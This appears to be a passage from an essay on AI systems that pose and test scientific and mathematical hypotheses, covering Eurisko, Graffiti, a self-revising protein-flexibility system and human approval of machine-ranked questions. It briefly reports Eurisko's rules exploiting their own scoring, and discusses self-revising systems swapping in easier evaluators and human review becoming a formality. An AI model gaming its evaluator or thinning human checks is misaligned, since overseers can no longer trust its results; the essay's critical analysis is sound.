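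DiscoPER, the system in *Autonomous Scientific Discovery via Iterative Meta-Reflection* (2026), can start with a dataset and no questions. It writes each hypothesis as a program that examines the data and returns "supported" or "rejected" with statistical evidence. It then uses the accepted claims to choose where to look next. The statistics help to judge whether a claim is true, but they don't measure its importance. A system that tests 1,000 false hypotheses at the usual 5% threshold will also accept about 50 of them unless it corrects for the number of tests.

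### Conjectures from machines

Computers were choosing mathematical concepts long before language models. Cao and Yang discuss Douglas Lenat's Automated Mathematician, which randomly changed small programs and used rules of thumb to decide which resulting concepts were interesting. Lenat's next system, Eurisko, could also revise those rules, including those for deciding what was worth pursuing. Some rules then came to exploit the scoring instead of finding better concepts. Lenat later realised that much of the first system's apparent creativity came from its programming language, in which random changes often happened to produce meaningful mathematics.

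Graffiti, a program that Siemion Fajtlowicz developed in the 1980s, had clearer success. It proposed inequalities between properties of graphs. Later versions kept an inequality only if it held for every graph in the program's collection and gave a tighter bound than earlier conjectures for at least one of those graphs. Graffiti conjectured, for example, that the average distance between two points in a connected graph is never more than the size of the largest set of points in which no two are joined. Fan Chung proved this in *The Average Distance and the Independence Number* (1988).

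A machine can therefore pose a question that a good mathematician considers worth answering. But Fajtlowicz chose the field and the kind of statement, and mathematicians decided which conjectures to work on. Many current hopes for AI are more ambitious. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026) write of great hope that AI will autonomously discover new mathematical concepts, which would change the terms in which people pose conjectures.

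### Builder and Breaker

In *Self-Revising Discovery Systems for Science*, Wang and Buehler (2026) try to build a system that can change its own vocabulary. They define discovery as adding a new kind of variable, operation or test to that vocabulary, and distinguish it from retrieving something known and from searching for new combinations within a fixed vocabulary.

One of their systems looks for a formula that predicts which parts of a protein are flexible. A component called the Breaker picks proteins likely to expose the current formula's weaknesses, and the Builder proposes changes. A gate then compares the old formula and the new one by their total description length,

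$$L(M,D)=L_{\text{model}}(M)+L_{\text{data}}(D\mid M),$$

which is the number of bits needed to state the formula $M$ plus the bits needed to describe the data $D$ with its help. Suppose a new term takes 15 bits to state. The gate accepts it only if it shortens the description of the data by more than 15 bits. Both formulas are refitted to the same data, including the awkward new proteins.

The gate accepted three revisions, which saved 9.0, 37.3 and 54.3 bits. The final formula is

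$$\hat B=\alpha+\beta\,\phi\,\psi,$$

where $\hat B$ is the predicted flexibility at one position in the protein, $\phi$ measures how loosely its neighbours hold it, and $\psi$ measures how much it takes part in the protein's slowest collective motion. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from fitting the data. Wang and Buehler regard the multiplication as the discovery. Both ingredients were available from the beginning, but the system had to add a new operation to combine them. The formula grew from 44 to 59 bits overall while the data grew from 122 to 1,171 observations, so it didn't simply accumulate a correction for every exception.

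The system chose its own test cases and revised its vocabulary, which is more than AlphaZero or FunSearch did. But Wang and Buehler gave it the quantity to predict, the physical model of a protein, and the gate, which it couldn't replace with an easier one.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Discovery Claims*, object that the gate uses only the revised formula and the evidence used to fit it. They would want a test from outside the loop and a check that the gains don't come just from more computing. In their own RNA design experiment, for example, a procedure they had built by hand appeared to solve 43 of 60 design problems according to the program it had optimised against, but only one of the 60 counted as solved when three prediction programs had to agree.

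The objection is reasonable, although the RNA result doesn't show that the protein formula is wrong, and the penalty for extra complexity gives some protection against overfitting. Testing the formula on proteins that somebody else selects would be a fairly easy way to answer the objection.

*Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) similarly recommends testing any system that revises itself on tasks chosen from outside, because a revision can change which problems the system selects and how it judges success. *Scaling Science* (2026) proposes a network of AI systems whose findings set off further investigations, and which would revise its evaluators when they turn out to be flawed. The two ideas are compatible only if something other than the revised evaluator also checks whether it has improved.

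### When solving becomes cheap

An obvious reply to the fourth version of the claim is that people can keep supplying problems while machines solve them. There is no sign of a general shortage of problems. Bloom's website still listed hundreds of open Erdős problems in August, and OpenAI found 4,000 problems to try. People also know directly what they want from medicine or engineering, such as a cure for cancer. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) expect that mathematicians will still be needed to formulate and prioritise questions, even if human participation in solving them no longer makes much difference.

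The counter-reply is that human choice will then hold everything up. If choosing and formulating problems takes a share $c$ of the total work, and machines do the rest $k$ times faster, the whole process speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{c+(1-c)/k}.$$

Research goes about nine times faster with $c=0.1$ and $k=100$, but only about twice as fast with $c=0.5$, and no improvement in solving can make it more than twice as fast in that case. So if Einstein and Infeld were right about where the difficulty lies, better solvers alone will help much less than their speed suggests.

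The formula assumes that people choose problems as carefully as before, but they may not need to. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the computing cost of an October result at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost about the same, trying all 4,000 problems cost between $400,000 and $4 million. At that price, a company can attempt every problem on a long list without first working out which are promising. This moves much of the human work to the end, when somebody has to decide which of 722 papers deserve attention. This approach works only where checking a result takes little time and money, which rules out drug trials.

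AI systems can take over some of the work of choosing questions without choosing their own goals. A system could propose questions, give its reasons, and let people approve the ones they want answered. Anthropic's biology agents did something like this when they filed 19 reports for people to read. Etingof and Gerovitch accept that AI may eventually become better than people at formulating and prioritising questions.

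Human approval can become a formality. If a system generates 1,000 questions and people have time to consider 20, its ranking has eliminated 98% of them before anyone looks. People could check the ranking by reading a random sample of the rejected questions. This would slow the work slightly but might reveal that the ranking doesn't match what they think matters. Laboratories competing with each other might skip even this check, under the kind of pressure Bengio and colleagues describe.
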